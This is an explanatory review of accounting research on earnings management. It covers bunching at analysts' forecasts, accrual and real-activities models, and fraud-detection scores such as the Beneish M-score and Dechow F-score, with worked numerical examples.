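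Suppose 100 companies would have missed the forecast by a cent, 140 would have hit it and 100 would have beaten it by a cent. If managers at 40 of the companies that were a cent short raise reported earnings by a cent, the counts become 60, 180 and 100. If they instead persuade analysts to cut their forecasts by a cent, the counts are the same. Researchers can't distinguish these cases from the histogram, so they have to examine the accounts and the history of the forecasts.

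There is good evidence that some companies raise earnings. Among the companies that settled lawsuits and restated their accounts, the jump at the forecast appeared in the original figures but not in the corrected ones. Guidance is harder to observe because much of it takes place in conversation, so Matsumoto (2002), in *Management's Incentives to Avoid Negative Earnings Surprises*, looked for its effect on the forecasts. She used past changes in earnings to predict what analysts should have forecast, and treated an unusually low forecast as a sign of guidance. If the prediction is $0.53 and the final consensus is $0.50, the forecast is three cents lower than expected. She also checked whether accruals were abnormally high, and concluded that companies used both guidance and accruals to avoid missing forecasts.

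If a forecast is low because the company honestly passed on bad news, it should still turn out too high about as often as too low. If companies keep beating the lowered forecasts by a cent or two, the forecasts have been lowered too far. Richardson and co-authors (2001) describe an "earnings guidance game" in which managers lead analysts to lower their forecasts to a level the company can beat. They note that almost all earlier research had found forecasts too high, while newer studies were finding quarterly forecasts too low.

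Analysts might also be cautious for their own reasons, but their average error is not a reliable measure of this. If 90 companies beat the forecast by one cent and ten miss it by 30 cents, the average surprise is −2.1 cents, which makes analysts seem too optimistic even though nine in ten forecasts were too low. Abarbanell and Lehavy (2003), in *Biased forecasts or biased earnings?*, found surpluses of both narrow beats and very large misses in real data. They linked both to unusual accruals, so some of analysts' apparent bias may come from managers, who add a cent to earnings in most quarters and take large write-offs in a few.

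Some forecast biases aren't caused by managers. Hong and Kacperczyk, in *Competition and Bias*, studied stocks that lost an analyst because two brokers had merged. With fewer analysts competing to be right, forecasts for those stocks became more optimistic in the following year. To distinguish an analyst's caution from managers' guidance, a researcher can compare each analyst's forecasts with those of others who follow the same companies. An analyst whose forecasts are lower than the others' for every company is probably cautious by habit, whereas guidance should lower all the forecasts for one company.

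### Estimating the hidden cost of meeting a forecast

Bird, Karolyi and Ruchti (2019), in *Understanding the numbers game*, try to learn more from the histogram by combining it with share prices. In their model, a manager weighs the stock market's reward for meeting the forecast against the downsides of manipulating earnings. Researchers can observe the reward but not the downsides, which may include the effort, the damage to next year's profit and the risk of discovery. They can, however, infer something about the downsides from managers' choices.

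As an example much simpler than their model, suppose that each possible earnings surprise would have occurred at 100 companies if nobody had responded to the forecast.

| Surprise without manipulation | −3 cents | −2 cents | −1 cent | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies without manipulation | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Companies observed | 95 | 85 | 60 | 160 |
| Share that moved to zero | 5% | 15% | 40% | – |

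Suppose that 40% of companies one cent short of the forecast raise their reported earnings to meet it, as do 15% of those two cents short, and that shares in companies that just meet the forecast do 2% better than shares in companies that just miss it. Managers who closed the gap must have thought that doing so would cost less than 2% of the share price, and the rest must have thought that it would cost more. So the cost of adding one cent is below 2% at 40% of companies, and the cost of adding two cents is below 2% at only 15%. If the same companies had raised their earnings for a reward of 4%, we would infer that the costs could be twice as high.

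In an earlier version, *Understanding the "Numbers Game"*, Bird and colleagues measured the reward with a regression discontinuity design, comparing share-price reactions just above and just below the forecast. The full model also allows for noise in the manipulation, so managers may miss the earnings figure they aim for. It gives the percentage of companies that manipulate earnings and the amount by which they do so. In the example, 60 companies moved, which is 15% of the 400 in the table but 37.5% of those that hit the forecast, so such a percentage is ambiguous unless the group is stated.

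Bird and colleagues then estimated the model before and after SOX, and found that the Act reduced earnings management by 36% by raising its cost. In the example, 38 companies would move instead of 60. The reward for meeting a forecast also rose over the same period, which ought to have encouraged manipulation, so the cost must have risen by enough to outweigh it. They explain the larger reward as a rational response by investors. If 60 of the 160 companies at zero have manipulated their earnings, investors have good reason to discount the result. If only 38 of 138 have done so, meeting the forecast is better news and the share price should rise more.

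### How much the model assumes

Gerakos (2019) discusses the model's assumptions, benefits and limitations in *Moving beyond histogram bin frequencies as prima facie evidence of earnings management*. Shore is more sceptical of all work based on bunching at the forecast, in which he includes Bird and colleagues' paper. He argues that selection and scaling can distort the histogram, that it is informative only about companies close to the forecast, and that guidance can produce the same pattern. He adds that bunching is a difficult way to measure how strongly earnings respond to forecasts. This last criticism seems a little unfair to a model that estimates how much companies manipulate, although its estimates still depend on the other three points.

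Guidance is probably the most serious of these problems. If half of the 60 companies in the example reached zero because analysts cut their forecasts, a model that attributes all 60 to manipulation will underestimate the cost of manipulation and overestimate how common it is. This could also affect the estimate for SOX. Koh and colleagues found that, from 2003 to mid-2006, companies relied less on discretionary accruals to meet forecasts and more on guidance than they had before the scandals. Companies that switched would still just meet the forecast, so manipulation may have fallen more than the histogram suggests.

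The measured reward is uncertain too. The companies just above the forecast include those whose managers could find another cent, and these may well be healthier, so some of the 2% could be investors' response to other good news. The 2% may also leave out part of the reward, because the executives whom Graham and colleagues surveyed cared about their reputations as well as the share price. If managers gain in ways the share price doesn't reflect, the true cost of manipulation is higher than the estimate.

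The 2003 settlement over investment research changed how many stock analysts worked, and it may also explain part of the SOX effect estimated by the model.

Bertomeu, Cheynel and colleagues (2018), in *Is Earnings Management Really Rampant?*, also estimate the cost of earnings management and how much earnings management that cost implies, but they base their estimates on how earnings and share prices vary across companies. These estimates are a useful comparison because they don't depend on how many companies beat or miss a forecast by a cent.

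### Do earnings follow a forecast that changes by accident?

Shore's own method uses mergers between brokers instead of the histogram. Merging brokers often dismiss analysts, which changes the consensus forecast for the companies those analysts covered, for a reason unrelated to the companies' business. Suppose five analysts follow a company, and one habitually forecasts five cents more than the others. If she loses her job in a merger, the mean forecast falls by one cent. If the company's earnings then fall by about a cent, the forecast has probably influenced them.

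Shore found 27 mergers of US brokers between 1994 and 2019, after which 232 analysts stopped forecasting. He estimated each analyst's habitual optimism by comparing forecasts for the same company and year. He then used the optimism of the departing analysts, relative to everyone covering the company, to predict how the consensus would change. This is an instrumental variable design, which uses only the part of the change in forecasts that comes from which analysts happened to leave. At merging brokers, the analysts who left did not differ significantly in optimism or accuracy from those who stayed.

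A change of one standard deviation in the consensus forecast moved earnings in the same direction by 1.04 standard deviations, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.5 to 1.6. The effect is therefore unlikely to be chance, but the data are also compatible with a response half as large as the estimate. Managers' guidance to analysts can't easily explain the effect, because it doesn't determine which analysts lose their jobs in a merger.

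Earnings responded about equally to higher and lower forecasts. This doesn't fit well with a model in which managers care only about crossing the threshold, since a manager whose forecast falls has already met it and doesn't need to act. But she might hold back some profit for a harder year, as managers do in Yim's model, and earnings would then move in both directions.

Shore concludes that the response came entirely through accruals. The estimates of 1.42 for accruals and −0.06 for cash flow support this, but both are imprecise. The 95% interval for cash flow runs from about −1.4 to 1.3, so changes in operations could have produced much of the response. The study also cannot confirm or refute the 36% fall after SOX, because its estimates, 1.09 before the Act and 1.00 after it, both have wide margins of error.

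Some doubts about the design remain. A company that loses an analyst also loses some outside scrutiny, which could affect its accounts directly. This is unlikely to explain the whole result, because Shore controls for the number of analysts and gets similar results from companies that lost an analyst at some point. Managers might also treat the forecast as information and set budgets by it, in which case earnings would follow the forecast without anyone trying to please investors.

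### Is it still worth just meeting the forecast?

The jump at the forecast has lasted longer than the jump at zero profit. *The Macro Impact of Short-Termism* shows that profits in 30 years of US results bunch at or just above the forecast, while narrow misses are relatively rare. The 2025 study of quarterly accounts that found a lasting jump at zero profit also examined 138,160 annual and 339,500 quarterly forecast errors (forecast minus earnings) up to 2020. Narrow misses remained unusually rare after SOX in both sets. In the quarterly accounts, narrow beats were also rarer than expected, so many companies were landing exactly on the forecast. Accurate forecasting and rounding would contribute to that.

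Researchers disagree about how much investors reward companies for meeting or just beating a forecast. Koh and colleagues followed share prices from just after the first forecast for a quarter until the day after the results. After adjusting for the news in the earnings, they measured the extra return to companies that met the forecast or beat it by up to a cent. Before the accounting scandals, these companies earned a premium. From 2003 to mid-2006, that premium was gone, and the premium for beating the forecast by more than a cent had shrunk. Koh and colleagues infer that investors had become more suspicious, perhaps too suspicious, because meeting a forecast had become a better sign of future cash flow.

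Bird and colleagues found the opposite, a larger reward and less suspicion. The two studies measure slightly different things. Koh and colleagues compare companies that just met the forecast with all companies that missed it, after a rough adjustment for the size of the miss, whereas Bird and colleagues compare results immediately on either side of the forecast. The reward at the threshold could have grown while the average premium fell, if investors became harsher towards narrow misses and more lenient towards large ones. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation, so it would be rash to treat either result as settled.

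A third possibility is that managers now aim higher. Strategic Finance describes a study by Griffin and Lott of about 4,700 companies over 17 years. They found that just meeting the forecast had "mostly died out" and that large positive surprises had become much more common. The share of S&P 500 companies reporting one rose from 12.1% to 25.5%. Griffin and Lott suggest that investors had begun to penalise small surprises, so a company needed a large one to impress them.

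Large surprises became more common in adjusted earnings but stayed about as common under GAAP. Companies may have left more costs out of adjusted earnings, or analysts may have set their forecasts of adjusted earnings too low. A researcher can check the first explanation by comparing what each company excluded in quarters when it beat the forecast with what it excluded in other quarters.

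## Looking for the means by which earnings were moved

A company can reach a threshold by underestimating its bad debts, cancelling its advertising or having a good year, and a histogram of earnings doesn't show which of these happened. To tell them apart, researchers estimate what the company's accruals or spending would normally have been, given its industry, size and sales. They treat the difference between the actual figure and the estimate as possible earnings management. If managers caused the jump in the number of companies at the threshold, the companies just past it should have unusually high accruals or unusually low spending.

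### The Jones model of normal accruals

Researchers usually estimate normal accruals with a model that Jones published in 1991, or with the version that Dechow, Sloan and Sweeney modified in 1995. The modified version is

TA/A = α(1/A) + β₁(ΔREV − ΔREC)/A + β₂(PPE/A) + ε

- TA is total accruals for the year, which is profit minus operating cash flow.
- A is total assets at the start of the year.
- ΔREV is the growth in sales since the previous year.
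- ΔREC is the growth in receivables, the invoices that customers haven't yet paid.
- PPE is the value of property, plant and equipment.
- α, β₁ and β₂ are coefficients, which the analyst usually estimates from all companies in the same industry and year.
- ε is the residual, the part of accruals that the model can't explain. Researchers call it discretionary accruals.

A growing company normally has more unpaid invoices and more inventory, so β₁ is usually positive. Depreciation of plant and equipment lowers accruals, so β₂ is negative. Jones's original version leaves out ΔREC, so when a manager increases receivables by booking sales too early, it counts some of the resulting accruals as normal.

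An invented company had assets of $1,000 million at the start of the year and plant worth $400 million. Its sales grew by $100 million and its receivables by $30 million. The coefficients for its industry are 0.5, 0.05 and −0.06. Multiplying the equation by A removes the divisions.

| | Calculation | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Sales growth less growth in receivables | 0.05 × (100 − 30) | 3.5 |
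| Plant | −0.06 × 400 | −24 |
| **Normal accruals** | | **−20** |
| Actual accruals | | 10 |
| **Discretionary accruals** | 10 − (−20) | **30** |

The company's profit is therefore $30 million (3% of its assets) higher than it would have been with normal accruals. "Normal" means typical of the industry. The coefficients come from accounts that other managers may also have inflated, and the residuals in an industry average roughly zero, so the model can detect companies that raise their accruals more than their competitors do, but not a practice that the whole industry shares.

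### What else the residual contains

Dechow, Richardson and Tuna (2003), in *Why Are Earnings Kinky*, fitted the modified Jones model to 637 combinations of industry and year. On average, the model explained only 9.2% of the variation in accruals, and the rest counts as discretionary, whatever caused it.

Sales growth is one cause. Suppose the invented company's accruals of $10 million consist of $30 million of extra receivables and $4 million of extra inventory, less $24 million of depreciation. The increase in receivables is as large as the whole residual. A manager could have produced that increase by booking January's sales in December, but it could also have occurred at an honest company whose customers still owed 30% of the additional sales at the year end.

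Dechow and his or her co-authors' remedy for this has little effect.

They found that $100 of extra sales normally brings about $7 of extra receivables, which the modified Jones model wrongly treats as suspicious, so they added the $7 back. But the model multiplies that $7 by a coefficient of about 0.04, so normal accruals rise by only 28 cents. Adding the previous year's accruals and the next year's sales growth to the model helped more, raising the share of variation explained to 20%. Next year's growth matters because a company that expects to sell more has a legitimate reason to build up inventory.

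Poor performance also lowers accruals, even when nobody is trying to reduce profit, because a company in trouble runs down its stock and writes off bad debts. In *Performance Matched Discretionary Accrual Measures* (2002), a draft of a paper published in 2005, Kothari, Leone and Wasley measured how often this misleads researchers. They drew 250 samples of 100 companies from various groups, added no manipulation, and tested each sample for negative discretionary accruals. A sound test would report them in about 5% of samples. The ranges below cover different versions of the Jones model.

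| Group (lowest quarter of companies by each measure) | Samples with "significant" negative discretionary accruals |
|---|---|
| Sales growth | 33.6% to 70.4% |
| Earnings relative to share price | 84.8% to 88.4% |
| Market value | 34.4% to 44.4% |
| Operating cash flow | 61.6% to 68.0% |

Some of these companies may really have been lowering their profits, as Kothari and colleagues acknowledge, but that is unlikely to explain rates this high. *Detecting earnings management using cross-sectional abnormal accruals models* finds that the Jones models produce about the right number of false alarms in random samples. But companies that just reach a threshold are not a random sample, and neither are most other groups that researchers suspect.

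Acquisitions distort accruals that researchers calculate from changes in the balance sheet. If a company buys a competitor whose customers owe it $50 million, the buyer's receivables rise by $50 million without adding to its profit, but the calculation counts the increase as an accrual. Dechow and colleagues largely avoided this error by taking accruals from the cash flow statement.

The model may also be wrong. *Accounting for uncertainty* (2021) proposes a Bayesian method that averages the estimates from several models, so that the result doesn't depend on choosing the right one. Averaging should make the estimates steadier, but it can't correct for an innocent cause that all the models leave out.

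### Comparing each company with a similar one

Kothari and colleagues suggest subtracting the discretionary accruals of the company in the same industry and year with the closest return on assets. If that company has discretionary accruals of 2.5% of assets, the invented company's figure falls from 3% to 0.5%. Subtracting removes any effect of performance that the two companies share, and the analyst doesn't have to know how accruals vary with performance.

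Matching brought the rate of false alarms much closer to 5% in most groups. It can also change conclusions about real companies. Teoh, Welch and Wong had reported that discretionary accruals were high around the time companies sold new shares and reversed afterwards. When Kothari and colleagues repeated the study with matched companies, they found smaller discretionary accruals and no reliable reversal.

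Matching adds noise, because the matched company has random accruals of its own. It raises the standard deviation of discretionary accruals from about 10% of assets to between 14% and 16%. In samples of 100 companies whose managers had all raised accruals by 2% of assets, the test detected the increase only 30% to 50% of the time. It detected an increase of 4% about 90% of the time.

An analyst studying bunching at zero also has to choose the matching company carefully. If a company's profit is 0.2% of assets, the company with the closest return will also have a tiny profit, and may have reached it by the same means. In that case, subtracting one company's figures from the other's would remove the evidence. Matching on the previous year's return makes this less likely.

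### Checking accruals against later cash

Dechow and Dichev approached the problem differently in 2002. Most accruals in working capital represent cash that moves in a neighbouring year, so they should correspond to cash flows that actually occur:

ΔWC = b₀ + b₁CFO₋₁ + b₂CFO₀ + b₃CFO₊₁ + ε

Here ΔWC is the change in working capital, and the three CFO terms are operating cash flow in the previous, current and next year. Researchers divide all of these by assets. If the printing firm records $100,000 of unpaid work and its customers eventually pay $90,000, most of the $10,000 shortfall should end up in the residual ε.

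A company's accrual quality is usually measured by how widely its residuals vary over several years. This shows how unreliable the estimates are, but an accountant who is bad at predicting which customers will pay looks the same as one who is lying about it. The model also needs the next year's cash flow, so nobody can apply it when the accounts are first published. Gerakos and colleagues point out that it assumes errors reverse completely in the following year, which is reasonable for most unpaid invoices but less so for a contract that takes several years.

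### Do companies with small profits have unusual accruals?

Dechow and colleagues used their extended model to test whether raised accruals explain the jump at zero. Among 47,847 US firm-years from 1988 to 2000, they compared those with losses of up to 1% of market value with those with profits of up to 1%.

| | Small losses | Small profits |
|---|---|---|
| Firm-years | 797 | 1,646 |
| Average discretionary accruals, as a share of assets | 1.7% | 2.2% |
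| Average change in earnings the next year, as a share of market value | −3.3% | −3.8% |

Companies with small profits and companies with small losses both had high discretionary accruals, and the difference between the two groups was not significant. In the narrower bins beside zero, 61% of companies with small profits had positive discretionary accruals, against 63% of those with small losses. The average for all other companies was close to zero, so a researcher who compared companies with small profits only with these others would have concluded that managers had raised earnings.

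Dechow and colleagues then removed every company with positive discretionary accruals. If managers had used accruals to cross zero, the jump should have shrunk. Instead, the ratio of small profits to small losses in the bins beside zero rose from 2.30 to 2.45.

They could not confirm that raised accruals are the main cause of the jump. They also questioned the earlier evidence from Burgstahler and Dichev, who had found that cash flow and changes in working capital both rise around zero earnings. Both tend to rise with profit at any level, so an increase around zero is to be expected.

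Degiannakis and colleagues cite a similar result from an Australian study by Coulton and co-authors (2005), in which companies that just reached a benchmark had high discretionary accruals, but so did companies that just missed it. Perhaps managers at the companies that just missed had tried to reach the benchmark and failed. Dechow and colleagues suggest that a company might raise its earnings for three quarters, but its auditors might then refuse the last adjustments it needed. Bonus plans could also give managers a reason to raise profit whether or not it crosses zero.

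### Was the test strong enough?

Dechow and colleagues calculated that a difference of 0.7% of assets between the two groups would have been significant. They considered a difference of that size realistic because the groups' earnings differ by about 1% of market value. It would be realistic if most companies with small profits had raised their accruals, but the same paper estimates that 85% to 90% of them would have reported small profits by chance.

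If the other 15% raised their earnings by 1% of assets, the average for the whole group would rise by only 0.15% of assets. The test would find a difference that small about 7% of the time, barely more than the 5% expected if there were no difference. Not finding one is therefore weak evidence that managers left accruals alone. Removing companies with positive discretionary accruals is also a weak test if the measure is mostly noise, because removing companies at random would leave the jump unchanged. Dechow and colleagues acknowledge this in a note.

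Degiannakis and colleagues answered with a different test. They subtracted discretionary accruals from earnings and checked whether the jump disappeared. The jump they had found in reported earnings weakened (p = 0.072), and the jump in changes in earnings was no longer significant (p = 0.159). They took this as evidence that accruals are connected with the jump.

Dechow and colleagues had already shown why this is unconvincing. They also got a smooth histogram when they subtracted discretionary accruals, but it was just as smooth when they subtracted random numbers with the same average and variance. The random numbers had a standard deviation of nearly 11% of assets, about twenty times the width of a typical bin. Subtracting numbers that vary this much scatters the companies near zero across the histogram, so the jump would disappear even if no company had managed its accruals.

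### Discounts, spending cuts and overproduction

Managers may also have raised profit by changing operations, which accrual models can't detect. Roychowdhury (2006), in *Earnings management through real activities manipulation*, looked for three ways of doing this: bringing sales forward with discounts or easy credit, cutting discretionary spending such as research, advertising and training, and producing more goods than the company needs.

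Overproduction raises profit because accountants spread a factory's fixed costs over everything it makes. For example, a factory might have fixed costs of $100,000, spend $5 on materials for each unit and sell 8,000 units.

| | Makes 8,000 units | Makes 10,000 units |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per unit | $17.50 | $15.00 |
| Cost of the 8,000 units sold | $140,000 | $120,000 |
| Cost of unsold stock | $0 | $30,000 |
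| **Production costs** | **$140,000** | **$150,000** |

Profit rises by $20,000 even though the factory spends an extra $10,000 and has 2,000 units it can't sell this year. The last row is the cost of goods sold plus the increase in stock. Roychowdhury uses this total because it shows overproduction that the cost of goods sold would hide. Delaying a write-off of old stock doesn't affect the total, since it lowers the cost of goods sold and raises the value of the stock by the same amount.

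He estimates normal levels for each industry and year with three regressions. S is sales, ΔS is the growth in sales, the subscript −1 means the previous year, and A is again assets at the start of the year:

Cash flow/A = a₀ + a₁(1/A) + b₁(S/A) + b₂(ΔS/A) + ε

Production costs/A = a₀ + a₁(1/A) + b₁(S/A) + b₂(ΔS/A) + b₃(ΔS₋₁/A) + ε

Discretionary spending/A = a₀ + a₁(1/A) + b(S₋₁/A) + ε

The third regression uses the previous year's sales because a manager may have inflated this year's. A model based on inflated sales would predict higher spending, and the company would appear to have cut its budget when it hadn't.

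Roychowdhury applied these models to 21,758 US firm-years from 1987 to 2001. He compared the 503 firm-years that had profits of up to 0.5% of assets to the rest, controlling for size, profitability and the ratio of market value to book value. The figures are the differences between the two groups as a percentage of assets, and all are statistically significant.

| | Compared with all other companies | Compared with companies within 7.5% of zero | After performance matching |
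|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal cash flow | −2.0 | −1.7 | −1.2 |
| Abnormal discretionary spending | −5.9 | −1.8 | −4.6 |
| Abnormal production costs | 5.0 | 2.8 | 2.8 |

Cutting spending should increase cash flow, while discounts and overproduction should reduce it. The low cash flow therefore suggests that discounts and overproduction had the larger effect, unless these companies were doing badly. A company that is losing customers may have to lower its prices and cut its advertising even if it isn't manipulating its earnings.

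Roychowdhury's best answer to this objection is that production costs were higher just above zero than in any other bin within 7.5% of zero, including the bins for companies making losses. If weak business alone explained this, business would have to be worse at companies with tiny profits than at companies losing money. The spending pattern is less distinctive, because one bin below zero had even lower abnormal spending.

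Among companies with small profits, abnormal production costs were also higher at manufacturers, which can overproduce, than at other companies. They were lower where institutional investors such as pension funds owned more of the shares. Roychowdhury argues that experienced investors would have no reason to discourage these decisions if they were good for the business. This is sensible, though institutions may also prefer to buy shares in companies that are already well run.

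He found a weaker version of the same pattern in 1,352 firm-years that beat the analysts' forecast by one cent. Compared with matched companies, spending was lower by 1.7% of assets and production costs were higher by 0.8%. When he used the forecast as it stood before the year end, the evidence was barely significant. Managers have to cut spending before they know the final forecast, so this method works better for reaching a fixed threshold such as zero.

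### Are the amounts believable?

Besides doubting that academics can find what auditors miss, Ball (2013) calls the belief that earnings management is rife one of the "most incorrect" in accounting research, as Gerakos and colleagues report. He blames a research culture that tolerates inadequate methods. He also complains that the estimates imply implausibly large amounts of earnings management.

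Roychowdhury's figures are open to this complaint. The 5.9% of assets is an average over all 503 firm-years, many of which would have shown a small profit anyway. If only a quarter of the companies cut their spending to reach zero, each would have needed to cut it by about 24% of assets. Even the smaller difference of 1.8% would require cuts of about 7%. Some companies may have started with earnings well below zero, but it would be odd for cuts this large to leave them with a profit of less than 0.5%. Part of the difference probably reflects the kind of company that earns very little rather than deliberate cuts.

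Gerakos and colleagues try to get more plausible estimates by studying what happens to earnings afterwards. In one example, a company normally has sales of $100 and expenses of $60, but sales drop to $90 for one year. Its managers hide the drop by reducing reported expenses by $10.

| Profit | Year of the drop | Next year | Total over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No earnings management | $30 | $40 | $190 |
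| Underestimating bad debts | $40 | $30 | $190 |
| Cutting advertising | $40 | $25 | $185 |

The accrual only delays the loss, but the advertising cut costs the company $15 of later sales. Accrual management therefore reduces the accrual part of future profit, while real activities management reduces the cash part.

They applied this idea to US firm-years with small profit increases, comparing 3,268 without sales growth to 19,597 with it. Profits in the first group were less persistent, and both the cash and accrual components contributed to the difference. A mixture of the two methods would produce this result. But a company can't keep raising profit by cutting costs while its sales stagnate, so its profit might fade even if its accounts were honest.

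Their 2025 working paper also gives inconsistent estimates of the mixture. The introduction attributes 65% of the earnings management to accruals, but the best fit in the results gives 45%. The evidence that companies use both methods is more reliable than either figure.

The comparison at the analysts' forecast is cleaner. It is between companies that met the fourth-quarter forecast or beat it by a cent and companies that missed it by one or two cents. The first group's profits again lasted less well, but the reversal came only through accruals. This is plausible so late in the year, when provisions are easier to change than operations.

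### A bias from working in two stages

Most studies first use a model to calculate discretionary accruals, then run a second regression to see which companies have high ones. Chen, Hribar and Melessa showed in 2018 that this procedure can give wrong answers even if the accrual model is correct.

Suppose an analyst wants to know whether debt leads managers to raise accruals, and the variables in the Jones model explain 40% of the variation in debt between companies. The first stage removes everything those variables can explain from accruals, but the second stage uses the original debt figures. If debt is the only variable in the second regression, then

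estimated effect = true effect × (1 − 0.4)

so a true effect of 2% of assets appears as 1.2%. With more variables in the second stage, the error can go in either direction, and the analyst may find an effect that doesn't exist.

The simple solution is to run one regression that explains total accruals with the variables from both stages. Roychowdhury's study used two stages, as was usual at the time. He subtracted industry averages from his control variables, which reduces the bias but does not remove the part caused by sales differences between companies in the same industry. Repeating his tests in a single stage would show how much the bias matters.

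### Testing the models on known misstatements

Researchers can check whether a model detects earnings management by applying it to companies known to have misstated their accounts. Dechow and colleagues did this with 48 SEC enforcement cases alleging that a company had overstated its earnings. They sorted companies into ten groups by discretionary accruals, and the top group contained the most SEC cases. The extended model did no better than the modified Jones model, although it explained twice as much of the variation in accruals.

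Collins, Pungaliya and Vijh, in *The effects of firm growth*, changed the Jones model to account for accruals not rising in a straight line with growth and performance. Their versions produced the right rate of false alarms in quarterly data and still detected earnings management in a sample of companies that had restated their accounts.

A model that succeeds with such cases may not detect the small adjustments that would lift a company over a threshold, because the SEC tends to pursue large misstatements. Dechow et al. (2011) warn that the SEC may also prefer cases where the share price collapsed after the manipulation came to light, because investors' losses are easier to identify. They add that samples drawn from lawsuits and restatements have selection problems too.

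Discretionary accruals are weak evidence of earnings manipulation at a single company. The invented company's were 3% of assets, but the standard deviation among ordinary companies is about 10%. If discretionary accruals were normally distributed around zero, 38% of companies would have a higher figure.

An analyst can require a more extreme figure before suspecting a company, but she will then miss more of the companies that overstated their earnings. Taylor argues in *How Test Power Impacts Research Relevance* that accounting researchers give far too much weight to false alarms compared with missed cases. The right balance depends on how the analyst will use the result. An investor with many other companies to choose from loses little by avoiding an honest one, but a regulator can seriously harm an honest company by accusing it.

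## Scoring single companies for manipulation

Forensic accountants with thousands of accounts to choose from often use a score to decide which to examine first. The score combines several ratios from a company's published accounts into one number, and the accountants look more closely at companies past a cutoff. The best-known scores use ordinary ratios instead of discretionary accruals. *Predicting Material Accounting Misstatements* (Dechow, Ge and colleagues, 2011) gives some support for that choice. It found that plain accruals identified misstating companies better than the residuals of the modified Jones model did, even after performance matching.

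### The M-score

Beneish published the M-score in 1999, in *The Detection of Earnings Manipulation*. The score is the sum of eight ratios, each multiplied by a fixed coefficient, minus 4.840. Seven of the ratios are indexes that compare this year with last year, so a value of 1 means no change. Beneish (2023), in *Perspectives on Fraud Prediction Research*, lists the coefficients and flags any company that scores above −1.78.

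| Ratio | Calculation | Coefficient | Why it might rise with manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receivables index | Days of sales that customers still owe, this year ÷ last year | 0.920 | Early or invented sales leave unpaid invoices |
| Gross margin index | Gross margin, last year ÷ this year | 0.528 | Shrinking margins give managers a motive |
| Asset quality index | Share of assets other than current assets and plant, this year ÷ last year | 0.404 | Recording costs as assets delays the expense |
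| Sales growth index | Sales, this year ÷ last year | 0.892 | Investors expect fast growth to continue |
| Depreciation index | Depreciation rate, last year ÷ this year | 0.115 | Slower depreciation raises profit |
| Overheads index | Selling and administrative costs as a share of sales, this year ÷ last year | −0.172 | Rising overheads suggest a business in trouble |
| Accruals | Accruals ÷ total assets | 4.679 | Invented profit brings in no cash |
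| Leverage index | Debt as a share of assets, this year ÷ last year | −0.327 | Managers have lenders to satisfy |

Some of these ratios measure the traces that manipulation leaves in the accounts, while others measure pressure on managers, so an honest company with shrinking margins also scores higher. The coefficients on rising overheads and debt are negative, although both ought to be warning signs. Dechow and colleagues, summarising Beneish's results, list receivables, margins, asset quality, sales growth and accruals as the ratios that mattered, so an analyst shouldn't conclude much from the other three.

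A company with every index at 1 and no accruals scores −2.48. Suppose another company has sales of $365 million in both years and assets of $375 million. Its unpaid invoices rise from $60 million (60 days of sales) to $90 million (90 days), and its accruals are $30 million, or 8% of its assets.

| | Calculation | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| All indexes at 1, no accruals | | −2.480 |
| Receivables index of 1.5 | 0.920 × 0.5 | +0.460 |
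| Accruals of 8% of assets | 4.679 × 0.08 | +0.374 |
| **M-score** | | **−1.65** |

A company whose score is past the cutoff may have booked sales that never happened, or it may have replaced some small customers with a supermarket chain that takes three months to pay.

Beneish's slides label companies above the cutoff "likely manipulator", which is a stronger claim than his model supports. The M-score comes from a probit regression, so the estimated probability of manipulation is the area under the standard normal curve to the left of the score. This probability is 0.7% for a score of −2.48, 3.8% at the cutoff and 5% for the invented company.

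The M-score is also a poor tool for catching the small adjustments that cause bunching. A manager who turns a small loss into a small profit by raising accruals by 0.3% of assets adds only 0.014 to the score.

### Hits, misses and error rates

Beneish's slides give the scores of several companies that later collapsed or admitted to false accounts.

| Company and year | M-score | Estimated probability | Above −1.78? |
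|---|---|---|---|
| Satyam (Indian outsourcing), 2006 | −1.354 | 8.8% | Yes |
| Satyam, 2007 | 0.703 | 75.9% | Yes |
| Satyam, 2008 | −1.835 | 3.3% | No |
| Kangmei (Chinese pharmaceuticals), 2017 | −1.109 | 13.4% | Yes |
| Wirecard (German payments), 2017 | −1.161 | 12.3% | Yes |
| WorldCom (US telecoms), 2001 | −2.654 | 0.4% | No |
| Carillion (British construction), 2016 | −2.113 | 1.7% | No |

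Satyam said in January 2009 that it had inflated its profits for years. Its very high score for 2007 came mostly from an asset quality index of 7.04, but that index had been 0.039 the year before. The share of assets that the index tracks had almost vanished in 2006, then recovered in 2007 to about 27% of its 2005 level. With an index of 1, Satyam would have scored −1.74, barely past the cutoff. An analyst who sees an extreme score should check whether one index is high because the previous year's figure was close to zero.

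WorldCom shows how a large fraud can go undetected by the ratios. The company recorded running costs as purchases of plant, which the asset quality index excludes. Because accountants don't count purchases of plant in operating cash flow, the false entries raised both profit and operating cash flow, so accruals stayed low.

A few famous cases can't establish an error rate. According to Dechow and colleagues, Beneish collected 64 manipulators for a 1997 study, 49 from SEC enforcement releases and 15 whose accounting the press had questioned between 1987 and 1993. To develop the M-score, he compared manipulators with 2,332 other companies from the same industries and years. *The Detection of Earnings Manipulation* reports that the model identified about half of the manipulators before the public found out about them.

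Beneish also claims that the M-score has classified about 83% of companies correctly in the two decades since he published it. Almost all companies are honest, so this implies that the score wrongly flags about 17% of honest companies. Overall accuracy is a poor measure of success here, because a score that never flagged any company would be right more than 99% of the time.

### The F-score

Dechow and colleagues fitted their model to a much larger sample. They read the 2,190 accounting enforcement releases that the SEC issued between 1982 and 2005, and found 676 companies that had misstated at least one annual or quarterly report. The basic version of their score uses 494 firm-years with overstated earnings and 132,967 others. It starts from a weighted sum:

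V = −7.893 + 0.790 × accruals + 2.518 × change in receivables + 1.191 × change in inventory + 1.979 × soft assets + 0.171 × growth in cash sales − 0.932 × change in return on assets + 1.029 × issuance

The accruals here include long-term items. Soft assets are the share of assets that is neither cash nor plant. Managers can revalue these assets most easily. Issuance is 1 if the company sold shares or took on debt during the year and 0 otherwise. The logistic formula eⱽ/(1 + eⱽ) turns V into a probability, and dividing that by the average probability of 0.37% gives the F-score. A company with an F-score of 2 is therefore twice as likely as the average company to have misstated its earnings and been caught.

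Dechow and colleagues apply the model to Enron's accounts for 2000, the year before it collapsed. V is −4.575, the probability is 1.02% and the F-score is 2.76. Enron's accruals were close to the average for all companies. It scored highly mainly because 80% of its assets were soft, against an average of 52%, and because its receivables had grown by an amount equal to nearly 18% of its assets.

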